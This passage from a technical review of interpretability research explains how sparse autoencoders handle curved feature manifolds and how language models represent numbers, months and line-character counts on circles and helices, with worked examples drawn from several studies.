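If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the sum of i^−γ grows without limit. The most common manifolds then take up a shrinking share of the dictionary as it grows, and the number of concepts it covers rises in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the sum converges, so the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the dictionary and the number of concepts covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the most common manifold takes up about 30% of a very large dictionary, and ten times as many features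 cover only 5.4 times as many concepts.

A single manifold can do as much damage. Let the most frequent concept be a manifold with a loss of n^−0.1, let every other concept need one feature, and keep α at 0.5. On a scale where the manifold has frequency 1, the concept of rank i saves i^−1.5 when it gets its feature. In a dictionary of 100 features, the manifold's 37th feature saves 0.00191 and a feature for the concept of rank 65 would save very slightly less, so the manifold gets 37 features and 63 go to other concepts. The same rule gives these allocations for larger dictionaries:

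| Dictionary size | Features on the manifold | Other concepts learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 63 |
| 10,000 | about 6,950 | about 3,050 |
| 1 million | about 893,000 | about 107,000 |
| 100 million | about 96.7 million | about 3.3 million |

Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and also found about 3 million concepts in a dictionary of 100 million features. With β = 1, the manifold would take up only about 1% of the largest dictionary.

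### How close real dictionaries are to the bad regime

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty on single artificial shapes to see what β might be. On a circle, the loss fell gradually until the SAE had dozens of features. Four features are enough to reconstruct a circle, so the later gains come mostly from reducing the penalty. With four features, the activations sum to 4/π, or about 1.27, on an average point, while a single feature pointing directly at that point would need an activation of 1. Adding features can therefore reduce the penalty by at most 21%. In eight dimensions, the activations of the corresponding basis sum to about 2.33, so tiling the sphere with more features can reduce the penalty by more than half. Consistent with this, the loss on higher-dimensional spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 features, and β was only about 0.05 for spheres of dimension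 six to eight.

All the points on those spheres were the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept varied in intensity, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each direction of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

The encoder is a likely reason. A ReLU feature covers a small patch of a sphere by thresholding one weighted sum. If lengths vary, a point of length 2 at 75 degrees from the feature gives about the same sum as a point of length 0.5 exactly along it, so no threshold can pick out the patch. TopK encoders can select by angle whatever the length. Michaud and colleagues did not test them, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

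Estimates of α are even weaker. Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and from these they suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their definition makes the slope −(1+α), so those slopes would give a negative α and put the SAEs in the good regime for any β. Tiling also flattens the slope by splitting one frequent concept into many rarer features, so neither reading is reliable. They derive a second estimate, 0.07 to 0.34, from the exponents by which language models improve with size, but they call it highly speculative.

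They also looked for tiling directly. Features packed closely along a low-dimensional shape should have neighbours pointing almost the same way, but few features in SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one the researchers examined, all those neighbours had stopped firing. In SAEs for Inception, an image classifier, many more features had neighbours pointing almost the same way, though these could be duplicates. The check can detect only dense tiling. For example, twelve features spaced evenly round a circle have neighbours at a cosine of 0.87 and would not stand out.

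Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the bad regime, but they regard variation in intensity as the best argument against it. In the Llama results of Bhalla and colleagues, the dictionaries used more features for each shape than the shape has dimensions, but far fewer than the millions in the simulation.

Dictionaries also miss rare concepts when no manifolds compete with them for features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built activations from 3,200 random straight directions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much more frequent than others, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This is partly due to training. *Inference and learning in sparse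 autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the average update to a feature is proportional to how often it is active, so a concept that is a thousand times rarer gets updates that are on average a thousand times smaller for the same error.

### Leftover error, layer by layer

If curved shapes are hard to rebuild, layers with more curvature should have more leftover error. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this on all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 68 layers between them. OpenAI researchers had earlier fitted a formula to SAEs at one layer of GPT-4. At a fixed number of active features, it has the form

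$$\text{error}(n) = A\,n^{-r} + B$$

where n is the size of the dictionary, r is the rate at which extra features reduce the error, and B is a floor. Most Gemma layers have SAEs in only two sizes, too few to separate r from B. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted one slope with no floor at every layer, and the full formula at the six layers with more sizes.

They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension from the distances between an activation and its two nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. For curvature, they fitted one flat patch to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. If the surface bends, more of the variance falls outside the wider patch than the narrow one, and the curvature score is the size of that increase, which is about zero on a flat surface.

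Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in slope across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model, with more curved layers gaining less from extra features. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 88% and 81%. These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear, because almost any two quantities that change smoothly through a network will correlate. A flexible curve fitted to layer depth alone accounted for 99% of the variation.

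A harder test was to predict whole blocks of adjacent layers held out of the fit. Curvature and dimension together gave an R² of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model. The best formula based on depth scored −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average. This is good evidence that the geometric measurements carry information about particular layers. It doesn't show causation, and geometry could not predict what remained after the flexible depth curve was subtracted.

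They looked for a cause in 150 artificial manifolds, varying dimension and curvature separately. The TopK SAEs had dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 features, with 32 active at a time. Dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error left at the largest size, 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly.

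These percentages cover only shapes with seven or more dimensions. For shapes with fewer dimensions, 32 active features are enough to span both the flat patch around a point and the directions in which the shape first bends away from it, so curvature doesn't have to leave an error. The obstacle is therefore curvature combined with a tight limit on active features.

In Gemma, too, curvature seems to increase error by raising the floor. At the three 2B layers with enough dictionary sizes, the slope fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but the rate r in the full formula, which includes the floor, stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. The fitted floors at the six layers rose with curvature and dimension in both models, which Zaher and colleagues treat as suggestive. Undertraining may have raised some of these floors, since the dictionaries with a million features received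 about a quarter of the training they probably needed.

Curvature is a less absolute limit than the "wall" in the paper's title suggests. An unlimited dictionary could have a feature aimed at every point, and with an ideal encoder the error would then vanish, as it does for the tiled circle. This contradicts an appendix to the paper, which argues that with few active features, curvature leaves an error even in an unlimited dictionary. The paper's conclusion makes the more careful claim that the error shrinks only slowly over the dictionary sizes anyone can train.

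The curvature score also describes the whole cloud of activations at a layer, and a weekday circle is only a tiny part of that cloud. The score could be high even if every concept were a straight direction, because a wider neighbourhood includes activations with other concepts active, and these would stick out of the original flat patch. The Gemma results therefore link leftover error to the shape of the cloud, but they do not show how much of that shape comes from feature manifolds.

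### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it in two by fitting the best linear map from the activation **x** to the SAE's error:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

The part W**x** is the linear error and the remainder **r** is the nonlinear error. The split is useful because a straight concept missing from the dictionary still has its own direction in **x**, roughly perpendicular to the others, so a linear map can extract it. Errors in the features the SAE has learned, such as a wrong strength, depend on the encoder's thresholds and are much harder for a linear map to predict.

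Across SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. For these SAEs and others for Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variation in error size across tokens. As dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant over more than a tenfold increase in dictionary size at the middle layers with the most SAEs to compare, and fell somewhat at other layers.

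Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned concepts. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. A stronger encoder, which searched for the best feature strengths using the same dictionary, cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

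Curved features could produce nonlinear error. On the circle with 32 features and one active at a time, the error switches sides as the point passes each feature, and the best linear map accounts for only about 0.3% of it. But the variance of that error should fall to about a quarter each time the number of features on the circle doubles. A nonlinear part that stays constant as the dictionary grows therefore can't come mainly from shapes that keep gaining features. It could come from shapes that gain none, or from structure with too many dimensions for a few active features to span. Engels and colleagues allow for such dense structure in their model of activations, but suspect that most of the nonlinear part is error the SAE introduces. They did not trace any of it to a known manifold.

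The share of variance an SAE leaves unexplained depends on which variance is counted. Delisle and Tan report SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance, nearly all of which lies along one direction. Outside that direction, the same SAEs leave 33% of the variance unexplained. Across the models they tested, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%, so an SAE that explains nearly all of the total variance could still miss a lot of structure, curved or straight.

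### What more features would repair

The case for a larger dictionary is clearest for straight concepts that the current one has not learned. The shrinking linear error suggests that enlarging the dictionary recovers them, provided the training data contain enough examples. Olah estimated that dictionaries cover too few concepts by a factor of 100 or more. Covering 100 times as many concepts takes about 100 times as many features in the good regime, but about 530 times as many when α = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

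A larger dictionary would also reduce the error on a coarsely tiled curve, but each label would then describe a smaller stretch of it, making the whole shape harder to see from the labels. When the shape has many dimensions, enlarging the dictionary improves even the reconstruction slowly, and allowing more active features works better.

Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error at Gemma's middle layers did not change with SAE size over the range they studied, and they conclude that SAEs need to be better, not just bigger. The outputs of SAEs on the preceding attention and MLP layers predicted between 4% and 14% of this error, which suggests that some of it has structure that a dictionary for a single layer does not capture.

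## Adding numbers by moving around circles

Addition is the best-studied case of a network computing with a curved shape. Adding on a circle takes only two lines of trigonometry, so researchers know what to look for in a network's weights and activations. They first found this method in tiny networks trained only to add, then looked for it in language models.

### Small networks that add on a clock

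In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it had to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right, so it had learned more than a table of answers.

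The network stored each number a as the cosine and sine of ωa for a few values of ω, each a whole multiple of 2π/113. Researchers call such a pair a Fourier feature. The pair places the number on a circle at the angle ωa. To add b, the network has to find the point at the angle ω(a + b), which the angle-sum identities give:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

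$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

Together, these rotate a's point by b's angle. Rotation by a fixed amount, such as two days on the weekday circle, is a linear map, but here the amount depends on b, and every term multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. The network therefore needs a component that can multiply, at least approximately.

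The network then gives every candidate answer c a logit, the raw score that determines how probable that answer is. The logits are close to a weighted sum of cos ω(a + b − c) over five frequencies ω, and each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. Five frequencies separate the answers much better, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. The weighted sum accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

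In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock, after sums such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. They also found networks that had the same circles but added differently. Attention in these networks was constant, so it could not do the multiplication that the Clock requires. Instead, the networks averaged the points for a and b. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle at angle ω(a + b)/2, so the line identifies the sum. Finding the line takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza because each answer has its own pair of slices inside the circle.

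The Pizza works poorly when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which is on every line. As expected, the logit of the right answer in the networks with constant attention depended on how far apart the two numbers were. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits that came from one circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A plot of the stored numbers would have shown a circle in both kinds of network, without revealing that they added differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks still share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

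### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They grouped dictionary features whose directions had high cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting point clouds for irreducible shapes.

Real data never meet the definition of irreducibility exactly, so they scored each two-dimensional cloud on two measures. The first is how much you can learn about a point's second coordinate from its first, at the rotation that makes this smallest. Latitude and longitude would score near zero if they varied independently. The second is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. If each breed of dog had its own direction, this share would be high, because most breeds would have a value of zero along any one of those directions. A circle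 scores high on the first measure and low on the second.

In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is better evidence that the measures work than that they can discover such groups automatically. They could not tell whether the other high-ranking groups were shapes they had failed to interpret.

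The search works because the dictionary tiles the circle with features, and neighboring features point in similar directions, so they end up in one group. This splitting makes the shape harder to read from the features' labels, but it made the circle easier to find. If the dictionary had captured the circle with four features in opposite pairs, no two of them would have had a positive cosine similarity, and grouping by similarity would have put them in separate groups.

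To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough to do the addition.

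In Mistral and Llama, they then changed the activation on the token for the starting day. They fitted a plane in which the seven days lay on a circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that started on that other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

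They repeated the test in Mistral with the plane given by the dictionary features at layer 8. It worked slightly less well there than a plane fitted directly to the prompts, but when they used both planes at layer 6, the dictionary's plane still worked and the fitted one had no effect. This favours sparse dictionaries, since the dictionary gave a more widely useful plane than a probe made for the task.

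The intervention shows that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but not that they add two days by moving around it. A model that read "Tuesday" from the circle and then did the sum another way would respond to the intervention in the same way.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found little evidence that the model uses them. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted for a train by about a minute, while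 a push of the same size along a late-to-early direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. In this model, at least, the weekday circle looks like seven separate positions with nothing meaningful between them. Weekdays themselves come in seven separate values, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that the activation for a number a is a linear combination of nine quantities:

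$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

T is the period, so positions on the circle for T = 10 repeat every ten numbers. The list also includes a itself, which adds a straight direction and stretches the circles into a helix. For T = 2 the sine is always zero, so the "circle" is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

They tested the helix by replacing activations in GPT-J. While the model read one sum, they replaced the activation on its first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the real activation for the new number, 6.13 with the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted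 to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable terms does not by itself explain the result.

GPT-J stores more about a number than the helix captures. In multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variation. The helix also did worse than those directions on whole-number division and solving a simple equation.

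Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models store numbers on circles rather than on a line because a line demands too much precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. They call this result preliminary.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b there, and the MLP layers from 19 onwards turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as the Clock, but they could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines. They showed that the model takes circles for two numbers and produces circles for the sum, but Zhong and colleagues had already found in small networks that more than one calculation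 can do this. The helix for the sum also explained less about the last token in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, which suggests that Llama adds partly in another way.

### Working out 6 + 8

The sum 6 + 8 shows what each circle contributes.

With a period of 2, each step is half a turn. Both 6 and 8 are even, so they sit at 0 degrees. Their angles add to 0 degrees, so the sum is even.

With a period of 5, each step is 72 degrees. The number 6 is one full turn plus one step, which puts it at 72 degrees, and 8 is at 216 degrees. The angles add to 288 degrees, which is four steps, so the answer leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The identities give the same result from the coordinates. For example, the cosine of the sum is 0.309 × (−0.809) − 0.951 × (−0.588) = 0.309, which is the cosine of 288 degrees.

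With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, which puts 6 at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. These add to 504 degrees, or 144 after removing a full turn. That is four steps, so the sum of 6 and 8 ends in 4.

All three periods divide 10, so 4, 14, 24 and 34 have the same position on every one of these circles. Together, the circles determine only the last digit. To distinguish 14 from other numbers ending in 4, the model needs circles with longer periods. On a circle with a period of 20, for example, 14 is at 252 degrees, while 4 and 24 are both on the opposite side at 72 degrees.

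The table shows scores for some candidate answers, calculated as Nanda and colleagues described, by adding the cosines of each answer's angular distances from 14 on the circles. Every circle has equal weight here, but a real model may weight them differently.

| Candidate | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Periods 20, 50 and 100 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 2.94 | 3.06 |
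| 4 | 3.00 | 0.12 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

The long periods rule out 4 and 34 but barely separate 14 from 13, so a little noise could change the answer to a neighbouring number. The short periods clearly rule out 13. A model that used only the period of 100 could in principle tell all the numbers below 100 apart, but it would have to place them very precisely on the circle.

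GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. An answer that is off by 10 has the same position on the three short circles as the right one. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry a ten, and found that it was no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits required a carry.

No combination of these six circles can separate 14 from 114, because all six periods divide 100. A model that answers correctly in the hundreds needs something else, such as the straight direction in the helix.

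### How Llama adds six months to August

After the work of Engels and colleagues, the natural guess was that a language model would answer "What month is six months after August?" by adding angles on a circle. If the months are spaced 30 degrees apart, with August at 240 degrees, then adding six months means adding 180 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where February is.

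Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that to work out which month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the addition in base 10, using the same part of the network as it does for "6 + 8 =". They studied four tasks: months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary addition of numbers up to 100.

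The model's errors suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle, since passing December would then be no harder than passing any other month. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of those that ran past December. Offsets of more than a year explain some of that drop. With offsets of twelve months or fewer, the figures imply that the model still answered only about two-thirds of the questions that ran past December correctly.

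**Swapping a learned subspace.** To find where the sum takes place, the researchers used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small subspace of the activation that holds one chosen variable, such as the starting month. It takes an original prompt with activation **h**ₒ and another prompt with activation **h**꜀, and swaps only the part inside the subspace:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_o + R\,(R^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c - R^{\top}\mathbf{h}_o)$$

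The columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one. Training adjusts only R, leaving the language model unchanged, to make swaps produce the answers expected if the subspace holds the variable. For example, if the starting month from "six months after October" replaces the one in "two months after April", the model should answer December. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and measured accuracy on 512 others, with up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition.

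On the last token, just before the MLP at layer 18, swaps of the starting point or the offset worked 93% to 99% of the time in the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month was about 80 points lower. Swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks. The two inputs go into this MLP separately and come out combined. The pattern is weaker for ordinary addition, where swaps of either number worked only about 62% to 64% of the time even before the MLP.

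These swaps locate the calculation but don't show that it is addition. To test that, Feucht and colleagues swapped answers between tasks. They copied the contents of the answer subspace from when the model read "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time at layer 18. For months, they were about as accurate as the model is without intervention.

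In the other direction, the researchers put the subspace contents from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. The model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of answer, over 60% of swaps from months gave the predicted number, and none raised the probability of a month's name. Swaps from questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on whether the sum had passed December. These results are stronger evidence than the accuracy within each task, because the researchers trained each subspace on only one task, so training did not reward a match between tasks.

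The stray 114 would be expected if the swap mainly transfers positions on the six circles, which are the same for 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, where the sums are small. Addition requires the hundreds digit, which the swap would leave undetermined.

The results for weekdays were less consistent. The swaps between tasks made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but the later steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

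Feucht and colleagues next trained linear probes on ordinary addition to predict the cosine and sine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the same probes showed that the sums lay on circles with these base-10 periods, even though months, weekdays and hours repeat with periods of 12, 7 and 24.

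They also steered the model by moving its activation to a chosen number's position on all the relevant circles at once. Averaged over prompts, the output moved to the month, day or hour for that number. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied between prompts, with steering largely failing for "three months after January", for example. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work, presents the steering as proof that the circles are real parts of the computation, but says in a footnote that the enlarged circles leave the account "compelling, but incomplete". The swaps are better evidence because they insert values that arose naturally in another prompt.

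The weekday steering experiment also used only periods 2, 5 and 10 and targets 0 to 6, so it tested only the last digit of the sum. That digit does not determine the weekday, because sums of 3 and 13 end in the same digit but fall on different days. The model must get the tens digit from a source this experiment did not test.

The researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output points largely into the answer subspace for addition. They found 28 that passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. All the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours. The researchers then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy, with offsets of at most one full cycle for the calendar and clock tasks.

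| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution, but they are not the whole mechanism. Both tests left the rest of the network intact, and without the 28 neurons the model still did much better than guessing. The drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

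The neurons divide into groups by period. Those with a period of 5, for example, respond in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and they write to the plane of the period-5 circle. Each neuron adds an arrow in that plane whose length depends on its activity, and the arrows sum to one that points roughly at the right remainder. Two neurons handle parity (odd or even). When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours. In the equal-weight scores for 6 + 8, the parity circle supplies 2.00 points of 14's 2.94-point lead over 13, so losing it should have this kind of effect.

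Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. Their product could supply terms like cos ωa cos ωb in the angle-sum identities, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark had not been able to isolate. In ordinary addition, however, both readings in every neuron respond to both numbers, so the match with the identities is only partial.

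### The circle that does not do the adding

Llama does represent the months as a circle. Feucht and colleagues recovered this circle at every layer on the token that names the month. On the last token, layer 18 computes the sum, but their probes did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a structure is absent, and these probes searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a circle of months in the other directions. The swaps into addition prompts provide stronger evidence. They show that the information at layer 18 distinguishes sums of 3 and 15, which a circle with twelve positions would put in the same place.

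These findings are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle on the token for the starting day, in early layers. Later layers could read the day from that circle and turn it into a number. Engels and colleagues also worked with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and nobody has shown that Mistral adds in base 10. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and only questions that count forwards, so the same model may use a different method for "four months before July".

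Twelve correctly labelled month features would have hidden the circle of months from a researcher who started with a dictionary, but recovering that circle would have encouraged the wrong account of how the model computes the sum. A layer 18 dictionary feature that responded to both "6 + 8" and "six months after August" would have been a better clue. It would still cover only one position on each of several circles, and the neurons compute the sum by combining those positions.

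Feucht and colleagues saw that later layers convert 14 to February but did not work out how. Many of the model's errors seem to arise in this step. When the model answered a question such as "twenty months after October" wrongly, swapping its internal sum into an addition prompt produced the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases.

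## Counting characters and detecting the end of a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a language model that predicts such text must predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. Like arithmetic, the method depends on moving along curves, but here the researchers traced most of the calculation's steps, from the lengths of single tokens to the choice of a newline.

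### The line-breaking task

The paper's main example is a passage about engineers choosing a metal, with lines of up to 50 characters. The unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", uses 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only five characters and fits.

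To predict where a line of wrapped text ends, a language model must count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the line width, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not yet produced. Its input is a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It also has to infer the width from earlier newlines, each of which implies only that the words before it fitted and the next word would not have.

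The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

The researchers first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary and made little progress. They did not know that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width, or that it represents the width only on newline tokens. Their first probes also looked for a single straight direction. They made more progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raise or lower one another on one prompt. They built it from a crosscoder with 10 million features. For the aluminum prompt, the graph contained features for the current count, the width of the previous line, the characters remaining and the planned word "aluminum".

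Dozens of these features seemed to be vaguely about newlines when the researchers read example texts. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured each feature's strength on the rewrapped prose.

### Ten features and one curve

On the word "called", two of the active features responded to position in the line, one at character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged every feature's strength at each count and found ten that rose and fell smoothly along the line. These features respond to wider ranges as the count grows, so they are less precise near the end of a line. At most counts, two or three neighbouring features are active.

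The dictionaries tile the manifold with fairly few features. Dictionaries of three sizes had features with very similar ranges, although Michaud and colleagues had worried that a larger dictionary might keep dividing a manifold into smaller pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line fixes where the first range begins and so anchors the rest. They did see some splitting by context. Three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at every line width, another was more active in wide text, and the third was more active on lines that were nearly full.

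The researchers next averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages form a smooth, twisting curve, and six perpendicular directions account for 95% of their variance. The curve resembles a helix in the first three directions.

The researchers could rebuild the curve closely from the ten features alone, with slight kinks near the feature directions, so the dictionary had lost little information about the count. Ten features is also close to the number that compact capture would require for six dimensions, but each feature is inactive over most of the line.

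### Why a straight-line probe was misleading

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. It would be natural to conclude that the model stores the count as a length along one direction. But a linear probe only looks for a direction in which the reading grows with the count, and ignores how the activation changes in every other direction. Suppose count i sits on a helix at

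$$(\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i,\ ci)$$

Without noise, a probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers i perfectly, even if c is so small that nearly all the movement from one count to the next is around the circle. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the points lie on a line.

Even with an R² of 0.985, the typical error would be about five characters if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of five after layer 1. That error is larger than the margin in the aluminum example, where the word is only two characters too long.

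### Why the curve ripples

Activations for neighbouring counts point in similar directions. As the gap between two counts grows, the cosine similarity of their activations falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the way a signal oscillates around a sharp peak. It appears in the average activations, the probes and the feature directions.

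They explain it as the result of packing a sharp code into few dimensions. Ideally, each count would resemble its near neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, but this takes roughly as many dimensions as there are distinguishable counts. To see what happens with fewer, put the counts around a closed loop, so that each has an angle θ, and allow only five dimensions. The best approximation keeps the slowest waves: a constant, a cosine and sine that go round once, and a cosine and sine that go round twice. With equal weights, the vector for each count is

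$$\mathbf{v}(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\big)$$

and the cosine similarity of two counts at an angular distance Δ is

$$\frac{1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos2\Delta}{5}$$

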